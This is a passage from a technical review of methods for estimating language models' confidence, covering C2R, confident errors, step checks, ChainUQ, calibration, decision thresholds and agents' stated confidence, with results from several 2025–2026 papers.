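Sub-answers can also mislead the model that reads them. Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning, or C2R, therefore doesn't combine all the sub-answers' scores. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering*, have the model produce several answers, each from different sub-questions, and use confidence to choose among them:

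1. Ask the original question and score the direct answer by the probability of its least likely token. If the score is high enough, stop.
2. Otherwise, have the model write and answer five sub-questions.
3. Choose four different pairs of sub-questions. For each pair, put the two sub-questions and their answers in the prompt and ask the original question again.
4. Take the most confident of the four new answers. Use it only if it beats the direct answer's score by a set margin, and otherwise keep the direct answer.

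The sub-questions don't have to form a chain, so C2R needs no dependency graph. The table gives C2R's accuracy in percent with Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two sets of text questions, one with images and one with long videos.

| Method | MMLU | StrategyQA | MMMU (images) | EgoSchema (videos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.1 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 68.0 |
| All five sub-answers in one prompt | 67.7 | 65.3 | 47.6 | 69.0 |
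| C2R | 69.2 | 65.7 | 51.9 | 71.5 |
| Majority of 5 samples with reasoning | 68.3 | – | 51.9 | 67.0 |
| Majority of 40 samples with reasoning | 71.0 | – | 56.6 | 69.0 |

C2R does at least as well as sampling five answers with reasoning on all three datasets where Jang and colleagues compared them. On MMLU, C2R uses 5.7 times the compute of a direct answer, while five samples use 35.7 times, largely because C2R stops after the direct answer on 68% of the questions. Sampling forty answers is more accurate on MMLU and MMMU, but on MMLU it uses roughly 50 times as much compute as C2R.

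The margin in step 4 is necessary because reading sub-answers makes the model more confident even when its accuracy doesn't improve. Across three question sets, average confidence rose by 0.11 while accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. Jang and colleagues call this confidence inflation. A fixed margin of 0.1, with a stopping threshold of 0.7, worked almost as well as values tuned for each question set, perhaps because it roughly cancels the average inflation. Any comparison of a model's confidence before and after it reads its sub-answers needs a similar correction.

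Jang and colleagues also compared three ways of turning token probabilities into a score for the whole answer: the minimum, the product and the geometric mean, which adjusts the product for length. The minimum gave the best or joint-best accuracy for both models on all five question sets. On MMLU with Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy was 69.2% with the minimum, 68.1% with the product and 67.8% with the geometric mean. This is some evidence for using the minimum to choose between answers, but the comparison covered the tokens of one answer, not the steps of a chain. When they sorted the direct answers into ten groups by confidence, accuracy rose with confidence (average correlation 0.95). They report no such test for C2R's final answers, so it is unclear how well the final score separates right answers from wrong ones.

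Choosing among the sub-questions also can't help when none of them covers the missing fact. One StrategyQA question is whether the mascot of Bobby Jindal's high school would eat kibble. The mascot is a bulldog, so the model's direct answer of yes was right. Its sub-questions were about who Jindal is, what a mascot is, what kibble is and how mascots eat, but none was about which school he attended. One sub-answer was that mascots aren't living things and don't eat, and most of the new answers were wrong.

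## Wrong answers that receive high confidence

Agreement scores, sub-question checks and step-by-step scores detect wrong answers when repeated answers vary, two methods give different answers, or a step has low confidence. Some wrong answers show none of these signs. A model may repeat the same mistake however the question is asked. It may also get every step right and then submit an answthat contradicts those steps, or reach the same wrong answer through several different lines of bad reasoning.

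### The same mistake every time

A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples or ways of asking. Results from Madhwal and colleagues imply that stable errors are common even in strong models. GPT-5.1 got about 400 of their 1,433 questions wrong when it answered directly. It gave the same wrong answer to roughly 180 of those (46%) when it worked through the sub-questions, so the check accepted those answers.

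The obvious explanation is that the model has learned something false. But models also make confident errors on questions they can answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in small open models:

1. They asked each question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5, and kept the questions that the model got right every time.
2. They put a short text in front of the same question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that turned wrong.
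3. They measured the model's certainty in those wrong answers using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples.

With the threshold for each measure set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the child's request, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. The semantic entropy was practically zero, so repeating the question would have made this answer look more reliable.

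Chat models assigned higher probabilities to their wrong answers than base models did. About 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

These confident errors recur across introductory texts more often than chance would predict. With Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different introductory texts had an overlap of 36% (errors in both sets divided by errors in either), compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

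Simhi and colleagues also used three scores to filter out wrong answers, and the sampling score let through the largest number of confident errors. That score only counts distinct outputs, so it is the same for a 9–1 split as for a 5–5 split. Measuring the share of samples that agree might work somewhat better, but no formula can use disagreement to detect an error when all ten samples are the same.

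The true rate of confident errors may be lower than 10% to 40%, because some of the counted errors look like faults in the answer key. Two of the paper's six examples are doubtful. One model answered "species richness", the standard term, when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, but the key lists "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 remake, but the key lists the actress from the original series.

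*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range for confident errors, 9% to 43%, and shows that a strange prompt isn't necessary. Even prompts that asked for accuracy turned 4% to 12% of reliably correct answers into wrong ones. When told to be truthful, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Rewording the prompt can expose some of these errors, but not when the model gives the same false answer under every wording. Neither paper measures how often that happens.

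### Detecting an error doesn't supply the answer

Madhwal and colleagues looked at cases where each of two frontier models gave a direct answer that differed from its answer from sub-questions, and sorted them by which answer was right.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer from sub-questions is right | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Only the direct answer is right | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Both are wrong | 67.1% | 66.5% |

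Switching would hardly have changed either model's accuracy.

The 67% figure is probably too high. The paper's percentages for GPT-5.1 on Mintaka require at least 47 cases, but the check's precision and recall there imply about 19 disagreements. The other question sets show similar gaps. The extra cases are probably stable errors, where both answers were wrong in the same way, rather than disagreements. Without them, both answers were wrong in about half of GPT-5.1's disagreements. The direct answer was still right slightly more often than the other answer, so the argument against switching to it still holds.

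Some of these cases hardly involve two competing answers. When asked for the father of Anwer Ali's father, Gemini replied "the grandfather of Anwer Ali" directly and "Unknown" through the sub-questions. When asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 answered 159 km² directly, but through the sub-questions it named Lahore and gave 1,772 km². The reference answer is 310 km², which fits Ludhiana, in the Indian state of Punjab. Lahore is in the Pakistani province of the same name, so the question should have specified which Punjab was meant.

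### Right steps, wrong conclusion

Checking every step doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The model was asked whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. It wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. It then answered "*Please Give*".

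All five steps are correct. If each had a confidence of 0.98, the wrong answer would still receive their product, about 0.90, because the product doesn't include the move from the last step to the submitted answer.

To find out how common this is, Chu and colleagues gave three models without extended reasoning 866 multi-hop questions, along with documents that contained all the necessary facts. Two people judged each of the 2,598 responses, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the responses in which every step was sound, 145 (7%) were insufficient as a whole. Of these, 132 had a wrong final answer, and they made up 27% of all the wrong answers.

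These wrong answers fall into three groups. In 51, the model tried to work out something other than what the question asked. For example, it might correctly work out when construction of the longest road tunnel began when the question was about the second longest. In 69, the reasoning established the right answer, but the model submitted a different one, as in the film example. In the other 25, the reasoning stopped before establishing the right answer.

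Existing tools for checking reasoning against documents mostly miss these cases. Chu and colleagues tested three such tools. Two split a response into claims and report the share that the documents support, and the third scores the support for each step. In the film example, nearly every claim has support. With thresholds that kept at least 95% of the reliable responses, the best tool caught 11.0% of the 145 cases.

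Chu and colleagues therefore added two checks:

- **Does the reasoning address the question?** A language model sees the question and the reasoning, and judges whether the reasoning pursues what was asked, with all the conditions. The score is the probability it gives to "yes".
- **Does the reasoning establish the submitted answer?** An entailment model takes the reasoning as its premise and tests whether it implies that the submitted answer is the answer to the question.

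Neither check is given the documents, so neither can use them to fill in a fact that the reasoning left out. The table shows the share of cases each method caught at the same 95% threshold.

| | Cases | Best document checker | Addresses the question? | Establishes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 51 | 11.8% | 66.7% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning stops short | 25 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% |
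| Different answer submitted | 69 | 10.1% | 17.4% | 56.5% |
| All sound but insufficient | 145 | 11.0% | 42.1% | 42.8% |
| At least one unsound step | 539 | 40.8% | 51.8% | 13.7% |

Each check misses more than half of the 145 cases, but they tend to catch different ones. Adding up the better result in each of the first three rows gives 34 + 16 + 39 = 89 cases, so the two checks together would catch at least 61%. They would also flag between 5% and 10% of the reliable responses, which are 13 times as numerous as these cases, so there could be up to 191 false alarms. Even so, the first check seems worth its one extra call, because it also caught more of the responses with unsound steps than any document checker did.

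Each model answered each question only once, so it isn't clear how many of the 145 errors would recur under repeated sampling. A slip like the one in the film example might well be absent from a second sample.

Training can reduce the problem, but ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses made it worse. The share of responses that were sound but insufficient rose from 5.4% to over 10%, even as accuracy improved. Chu and colleagues also trained models on pairs of examples in which a change to the question had to change the reasoning, and a change to the reasoning had to change the answer. These models had the highest average accuracy, 92.8%, and 6.2% of their responses were sound but insufficient. That is still above the untrained models' 5.4%, but many more of the trained models' responses had sound steps. Among responses with sound steps, the share that were insufficient fell from about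 7.2% to 6.5%.

### Unanimous answers with unstable reasoning

Sampled solutions can agree on a wrong answer while their reasoning differs. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five solutions all end in the same wrong number, 20. The answers have zero entropy, but when the same model ranks the solutions several times, one of them moves from first place to last.

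Their method turns this instability into a score:

1. Sample five solutions to the question.
2. Pick four pairs at random that connect all five solutions, and ask the model which solution in each pair is better.
3. Fit a strength to each solution and convert the strengths into shares that add up to 1. A solution that the model clearly prefers gets a large share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 five times with new pairs.

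This takes 25 calls and gives two numbers:

Ambiguity = average of the entropies of the five rankings

Instability = entropy of the average ranking − ambiguity

Suppose there are two solutions and two rounds. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 in the first round and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second, the average ranking is even, with an entropy of 0.69. Each round has an entropy of 0.33, so the instability is 0.37. If both rounds give even shares, the ambiguity is 0.69 and the instability is zero.

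For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MATH-500 problem set, instability correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.37), while ambiguity correlated positively (0.42). Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that ambiguity reflects several plausible ways to solve the problem. A simpler explanation is that when all five solutions are right, there is little basis for preferring one.

They combined these numbers with the entropy of the answers and tested the result on five models and eight question sets. Some of the largest gains over answer entropy alone came from small sets of competition problems, but these gains have little to do with unanimous mistakes. In this evaluation, a question counts as reliable only if all five samples are right. Any disagreement then proves that a question is unreliable, and the only unreliable questions that answer entropy can miss are those with five identical wrong answers. If these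 make up a share u of the unreliable questions, and the answers have been grouped correctly, then

AUROC of answer entropy = 1 − u/2

Answer entropy already had an AUROC of 1.00 for two of these gains, Amazon Nova Premier on AMC-23 and Qwen3 32B on AIME-25. Neither case had any unanimous wrong answers, so the method must have helped by ordering the questions on which the samples disagreed.

MATH-500 is a better test because answer entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.84 on it. The best combination raised this by 0.025 to 0.065, depending on the model. If both scores make no errors when the sampled answers disagree, the combination has an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.68 for telling unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones, which is a small improvement over guessing for a method that uses 25 calls.

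The method doesn't work on HotpotQA, the only multi-hop dataset in the evaluation. The model barely favored any of its five solutions over the others, whether they were right or wrong. Adding the new score made results worse for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Solutions to factual questions tend to follow the same few steps, so ranking them mostly reflects style.

Chaudhury and colleagues checked that the signal came from the comparisons by replacing the model's verdicts with random ones on synthetic arithmetic problems. The average AUROC of the ambiguity score fell from 0.886 to 0.566, but for DeepSeek R1 it was still 0.743. Random verdicts can't contain information about correctness, so some other part of the procedure must be contributing to that model's score.

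### Right answers that get flagged

The opposite mistake happens when a model gives the right answer directly but fails on the sub-questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave August 5, 1948 as the birth date of Larry Elmore, the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. When it worked through the sub-questions, it named Keith Parkinson as the artist and gave his birth date, so the check flagged a correct answer.

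Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the model reached the direct answer by a shortcut, without the intermediate fact. The model is very unlikely to have guessed an exact date, so it must have some association between the book and Elmore's birth date. But one wrong sub-answer doesn't prove that it lacks the artist's name. It might name Elmore in most samples and Parkinson in a few. Asking the sub-question several times would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

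Another question was about the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. Gemini's direct answer, the Wilshire Grand Center, matched the reference, while the sub-questions led to Salesforce Tower. The paper attributes the difference to outdated information, but Salesforce Tower is the newer building. The Wilshire Grand Center is taller only if its spire is counted, so the two answers may reflect different definitions of height.

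Across the six question sets, the check flagged about 8% of GPT-5.1's correct direct answers. Correct answers with inadequate reasoning seem to be rarer when a model is given the documents. Chu and colleagues found 28 correct answers (about 1.3% of all correct answers) whose reasoning failed to address the question or establish the answer. Flagging such answers is a mistake only if the user doesn't intend to rely on the reasoning.

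### What a second model, retrieval and ChainUQ can fix

**A different model** is most useful against errors on questions that the first model can answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that the overlap in such errors between pairs of models was only 0.09 to 0.16. If both models make the same number of these errors, the second correctly answers 72% to 83% of the questions that the first got wrong in this way.

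Missing knowledge is harder to cover with a second model. On TriviaQA, each model reliably answered about two thirds of the questions, and the overlap between those sets was around 0.82. The same kind of calculation suggests that a second model lacks about four fifths of the answers that the first one lacks. When both lack the answer, they may still guess differently, which would flag the error without correcting it. The second model would also lack about 10% of the answers that the first can give (about 22% on Natural Questions), and could wrongly contradict the first model on those questions. These figures are for models of similar size from 2024. A much stronger checker would have fewer gaps, but it would then make more sense to use that model to answer the question directly.

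**Retrieval**, which means looking up documents and adding them to the prompt, is the natural way to supply facts that a model lacks. These facts have to come from outside the model, as another experiment in *HACK* shows. Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations in the direction typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the models could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions they had never answered correctly.

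Retrieval does little to fix faulty reasoning from facts to conclusions. In the study by Chu and colleagues, every question came with sufficient documents, but the models still got 18.6% of the answers wrong. In about 27% of the unsound steps, the models misjudged what the documents established, for example by claiming that the documents lacked the necessary evidence.

**ChainUQ** (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores a single response using both the model's internal states and its written steps. It leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small network on that model's internal states to predict whether the final answer is right. A second language model then judges whether the documents support each step, whether the step follows from earlier ones, and whether it helps justify the conclusion. A final stage uses these judgments to adjust the network's score.

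This approach mainly targets reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. It could catch the film example, since none of the five steps helps justify "*Please Give*", but Yu and colleagues did not test such cases separately. In principle, the model's internal states could also reveal a stable error when the model has the right answer stored. The evidence for this is modest. In *HACK*, similar classifiers trained specifically on confident errors did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods.

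The gain in ranking is small too. Yu and colleagues trained the network on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on four question sets.

| AUROC | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 0.749 | 0.624 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| ChainUQ | 0.759 | 0.625 | 0.751 | 0.658 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 3.1%, which matches a comparison with UHead alone. Against the best competitor on each set, the gain is about 1.8%.

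The step judgments seem to matter more for calibration. On HotpotQA, they lowered the ECE from 0.020 to 0.011 and the Brier score from 0.157 to 0.049, compared with recalibrating the network's score alone. On MuSiQue, the Brier score fell from 0.224 to 0.159, but the ECE rose slightly, from 0.017 to 0.020. Some of the improvement may be circular, because the judging stage supplies both the step labels and the verdict on whether the final answer is correct. The adjusted score could partly be learning to predict the judge's tendencies, and testing it against human verdicts would show whether it is.

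ChainUQ also needs access to the model's internal states, and it can't correct an answer it scores low. The two checks from Chu and colleagues need only text, so they are easier to add to an existing system.

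## Choosing a method and setting a threshold

When ordinary software can check an answer, for example by running code against its tests, nobody needs a confidence score. For other questions, no method has performed best in every comparison. It makes sense to choose two or three methods that suit the questions at hand and test them on those questions before setting a threshold.

### Picking candidates

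The table gives a first candidate for each kind of question and the finding behind it. All the numbers are AUROC.

| Question | Try first | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Several candidate answers with probabilities, in one response | 0.771 on TriviaQA, against 0.768 for semantic entropy from five samples (Wang and Zhang) |
| A fixed list of options | A probability for each option, in one response | 0.795, against 0.758 for ordinary stated confidence (Wang and Zhang) |
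| Linked facts, model without extended reasoning | Direct answer against one built from sub-questions | 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.65 for seven samples (Madhwal and colleagues) |
| Linked facts, reasoning model | Agreement among samples, then the sub-question check if money is left | Sampling was the better single signal, and the check added to it (Bottman and colleagues) |
| Calculation | Agreement and stated confidence from two samples | 0.842, against 0.713 for one stated confidence (Del and colleagues) |
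| Long text | Support for each claim among sampled texts | As good as more complicated methods, or better (Bouchard and colleagues) |

A user with access to the model's token probabilities or internal activations has better options, especially if the model is small. For Gemma 3 4B before any confidence training, Cacioli measured an AUROC of 0.701 for the entropy of the token probabilities and 0.805 for a probe, against 0.554 for stated confidence. The AUROC of probes at six positions in the network ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, so the position is worth tuning. Unlike token probabilities, a probe also needs training answers marked right or wrong.

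Stated confidence is a poor choice for most small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC values from 0.527 to 0.683, but these depend on the 3% to 13% of responses with stated confidence below the top of the scale. The other responses all have the maximum score, so no threshold can separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

Before choosing the sub-question check, it is worth reading 20 or 30 of the decompositions that the model writes. If a bad decomposition carries no information about whether the answer is right, the check beats sampling only when the share of sound ones is above

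v = (AUROC of sampling − 0.5) / (AUROC of the check with sound sub-questions − 0.5)

Based on the figures from Madhwal and colleagues, this is 48% for Llama-3.3-70B and 89% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the 86% a model in their study achieved.

### Running a fair test

1. Draw a few hundred questions at random from those the system will really receive, and find the right answers.
2. Set some aside for tuning prompts, weights and thresholds, and don't touch the rest until the end. Wang and Zhang tuned on 50 questions and tested on 500. Questions about the same document should stay on the same side of the split.
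3. Have every method score the same answers. Otherwise a method can look good because its answers were easier to judge.
4. Give every method the same token budget, counting the calls that write sub-questions and compare answers. The sub-question check uses nearly six times the tokens of a direct answer, so its natural rival is five or six samples.
5. Give every method the same help. If a person corrects the sub-questions for one method, the sampling prompt should include them too.
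6. Decide in advance what to do when a score is missing. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, software could extract a stated confidence for only 3 of 50 competition problems. In the study of small models, extraction failed on 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones, so dropping those cases would have made the models look less accurate than they were.

The standard error of a measured accuracy a on n answers is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 200 accepted answers at 90% accuracy, it is about 2 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. A method that accepts 65% of answers needs about 310 labeled questions to yield 200 accepted ones. Comparing AUROC values takes more labeled questions, because 200 answers at 90% accuracy include only 20 errors.

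A paired bootstrap tests whether the difference between two methods could be due to chance. Each round draws questions from the test set with replacement until the draw is as large as the set, computes both AUROC values on that draw, and subtracts one from the other. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) repeats this 2,000 times, discarding draws in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Both methods use the same draw so that one with many hard questions affects both. If the interval containing the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the test hasn't shown that either method is better.

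The paper doesn't correct for its many comparisons and calls its intervals exploratory. Someone who tests ten methods should expect one to look good by luck. If a method includes a fitted step, such as recalibration, the bootstrap should refit that step on every draw. When Lin and colleagues did this, the intervals for their fitted scores roughly doubled.

The labels need checking as well. *REALHOP* (2026) lists faulty reference answers in MuSiQue. One question asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, and the reference answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar. Mahmoud Mirza is also a child of his father, and all nine models gave his name. In another case, the reference answer is 1981 and the models answered "early 1980s", which may be precise enough for some users but not others.

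Even a small rate of such mistakes distorts the comparison. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the automatic judge rejects 5% of them along with all 100 wrong answers. It then marks 145 answers wrong, but 45 of those (31%) are right. If these 45 have the same confidence scores as the other right answers, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.71. A person should therefore read all the answers marked wrong, or as many as time allows, and a random sample of those marked right.

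### Turning a score into a probability

Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the labeled tuning questions. For a score s,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Fitting finds the values of a and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can work with few labels, but it does badly if the true relationship doesn't have the assumed shape.

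Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability that an answer is correct never falls as the score rises. It takes the share of correct answers at each score and, wherever a higher score has a lower share, merges the two groups. The table shows this for 200 invented questions with five samples each.

| Samples that agree | Questions | Right | Share right | Isotonic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
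| 2 or fewer | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 120 | 108 | 90% | 0.90 |

Answers with three matching samples were correct more often than those with four, so isotonic regression pools the two groups and assigns both a confidence of 52% (31 correct out of 60). It can fit any rising pattern, but with few labels it also fits noise.

Neither method can make a poor score informative. Lin and colleagues tested an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B whose stated confidence was higher in runs that failed, with an AUROC of 0.293. Isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it could at best give almost every case the same probability. The ECE fell from 0.650 to less than 0.001, the lowest ECE among the four scores they compared, but the AUROC rose only to 0.498.

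Recalibration can also fail when the questions change. In the invented example, all five samples agree on 74% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Suppose these rates stay the same on a harder set of questions, where the model is right 40% of the time instead of 72.5%. Unanimous answers are then right only 69% of the time, but the fitted table still lists their confidence as 0.90.

Those rates can also change on real questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* fitted a correction to token probabilities on some mathematics questions and applied it to other mathematics sets, where the corrected probabilities did worse than the uncorrected ones. Satellite image classifiers have a similar problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE on cloudy ones almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403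 after).

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tests how well a threshold carries over from one set of questions to another. It picks the threshold that catches a target share of wrong answers on 500 calibration questions, then measures the share that threshold catches on 1,000 test questions. The test questions always come from TriviaQA, while the calibration questions come from TriviaQA, another trivia set or school mathematics. A user can run the same test with two kinds of question from their own work, and should label a new sample whenever the mix changes.

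### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining gives 0. If the answer is right with probability p, answering gains p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses L times as much as a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.8 for L = 4, and 0.95 for L = 19.

For the 200 invented questions, L = 4 means accepting only unanimous answers. At L = 9, the threshold is 0.9, equal to the estimated probability that a unanimous answer is correct. That estimate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to determine whether to answer these questions.

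A yes/no check has no score to adjust, but the formula still shows whether to give the answers the check accepts. When the sub-question check accepts an answer from GPT-5.1, the answer is right about 83% of the time on FRAMES and 70% on MuSiQue. With L = 4, the accepted FRAMES answers are worth giving. Giving the accepted MuSiQue answers would lose 0.5 per answer on average, so the user should withhold them along with the rejected ones.

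Another option, such as sending the question to a reviewer, may be better than abstaining. If that option is worth v, the threshold for answering becomes (L + v) / (1 + L). Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time and costs 0.3 per question. With L = 4, a review is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.3 = 0.45, and the threshold rises to 0.89. But if the reviewer is right only 70% of the time on these questions, a review is worth −0.8, and it is better to abstain. Lin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, similarly describe the best cases to hand to an expert as those where the expert's advantage exceeds the cost of asking, which are not necessarily those with the lowest confidence.

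*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. This is the same rule, since t = 0.8 gives a penalty of 4. This approach leaves the decision to the model, which may not act on the threshold. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train models this way did not make them behave differently at different confidence targets. The paper presents a new training method that aims to do so. Without such training, it is safer to apply the threshold in the surrounding software.

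### What a low score can trigger

The best response to a low confidence score depends on its cause. Retrieval is best when the model lacks a fact, sub-questions when it has the facts but fails to link them, and a clarifying question to the user when the wording is ambiguous. Asking wastes the user's time if the model lacks a fact that the user doesn't know either.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Self-DC*, built an early system that chose its response by confidence:

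1. Score the question by stated confidence or average token probability.
2. If the score is low, search the web and answer from the results.
3. If it is high, have the model write a background passage from memory and answer from that.
4. If it is in between, split the question, put each sub-question through the same procedure, and combine the answers.

They tested it with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions that combined older facts with events after the model's training data ended.

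| Method | Searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 46.4% |
| Search for every question | 500 | 55.4% |
| Self-DC, stated confidence | 78 | 53.8% |
| Self-DC, token probability | 468 | 56.4% |
| Repeated search while reasoning | 1,500 | 64.6% |

The version of Self-DC based on stated confidence achieved most of the gain from searching with less than a sixth of the searches. The token-probability version searched almost as often as the method that always did, and its one-point advantage could be due to chance. Repeated searching was clearly the most accurate, so Self-DC is mainly useful when searches need to be limited.

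The evidence for splitting questions at middling confidence is weak. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers widened the middle band and so split more questions. Among the errors they examined, 40% came from sub-questions that repeated each other and 13% from irrelevant or wrong ones, such as "What month is it now?" Middling confidence doesn't mean that a question has several parts, so a system should check for that before splitting it. With stated confidence, the best center for the middle band was 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini, so a new model needs new thresholds.

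Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested a simpler trigger, any disagreement among five samples. They gave 130 prompts to two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, for 520 cases in all. When all five samples agreed, 9.5% of the answers were wrong. When any differed, 61.6% of the majority answers were wrong. The trigger flagged 60% of the errors and accepted 91% of the right answers. It missed the remaining 40 errors because all five samples agreed.

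These figures somewhat overstate performance. In 120 cases the task was to obey a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits, and the software recorded only whether each sample obeyed it. This is equivalent to checking the answer, and anyone with such a checker can reject the failures without estimating confidence. The AUROC was 0.963 on these cases, but only 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on school mathematics.

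With five samples, the smallest possible disagreement is four against one, which has an entropy just above 0.5. Every threshold up to 0.5 therefore accepts only unanimous answers, which is why Arana and colleagues got the same result for all of them. They concluded that the threshold needs little tuning, but raising it to 0.6 also accepts four-to-one splits and lowers accuracy among accepted answers from 90.5% to 84.2%. The majority answer in those splits was right only about 46% of the time.

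They then had the models answer again, step by step, whenever the samples disagreed. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, and to 100% when the models did this for every prompt. The 100% is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes on multiple-choice questions where its majority answer had been right 60% of the time. A scoring error seems more likely, and it would also affect the 92.3%.

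Repairing only the unstable answers took 737,865 tokens, 22% less than repairing all of them. The five samples seem to account for most of both totals. If so, and if every repair used about the same number of tokens, asking each question once, step by step, would have taken only about 264,000. Sampling to decide which answers need further work saves money only when that work costs much more than the samples, as human review usually does.

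### When the answer depends on many actions

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, for example by searching, reading the results and searching again. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. Two agents answered 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question. Two others carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with at most 50 steps per task.

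The table shows average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, early and late in the runs. Positive values mean overconfidence. The last two columns show the AUROC of stated confidence and of a baseline that uses only the step number.

| Agent | Early gap | Late gap | Stated confidence | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 | higher than step number | 0.495 |
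| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 steps. This is probably because successful runs end early, so most runs still going near the limit are failing, and the agents don't lower their confidence enough to reflect this. The early end of successful runs also explains why the step number alone predicts failure so well in ALFWorld. The step number is nearly useless for predicting failure on HotpotQA, where most runs take about three steps.

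Averaging over all steps hides how calibration changes during a run. For Qwen2.5-32B, early underconfidence partly cancels late overconfidence, giving an overall ECE of 0.125. Isotonic regression on all the steps together lowered this to 0.028 but left the gaps between confidence and accuracy at late steps almost unchanged. Anyone who recalibrates an agent's confidence should therefore check early and late steps separately, and compare the result with a baseline that uses only the step number. Using 25 labeled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and using 200 almost always did, but the labels did not improve the ranking.

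Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps underestimates the chance that a chain has no errors when errors tend to occur together. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, the product over 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs had no error by that point.

A warning also has to come early. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models had stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in that action. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, yet no more than 10% of them succeeded. The agents had spent too many of their 50 steps recovering.

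Repeated sampling is harder to use with agents, because each run of a task can have real effects, such as sending a message or deleting a file. An agent can still sample several options for its next action before carrying any out. Since stated confidence was high even at the first error, a system should require a person's approval for irreversible actions, whatever the confidence score.
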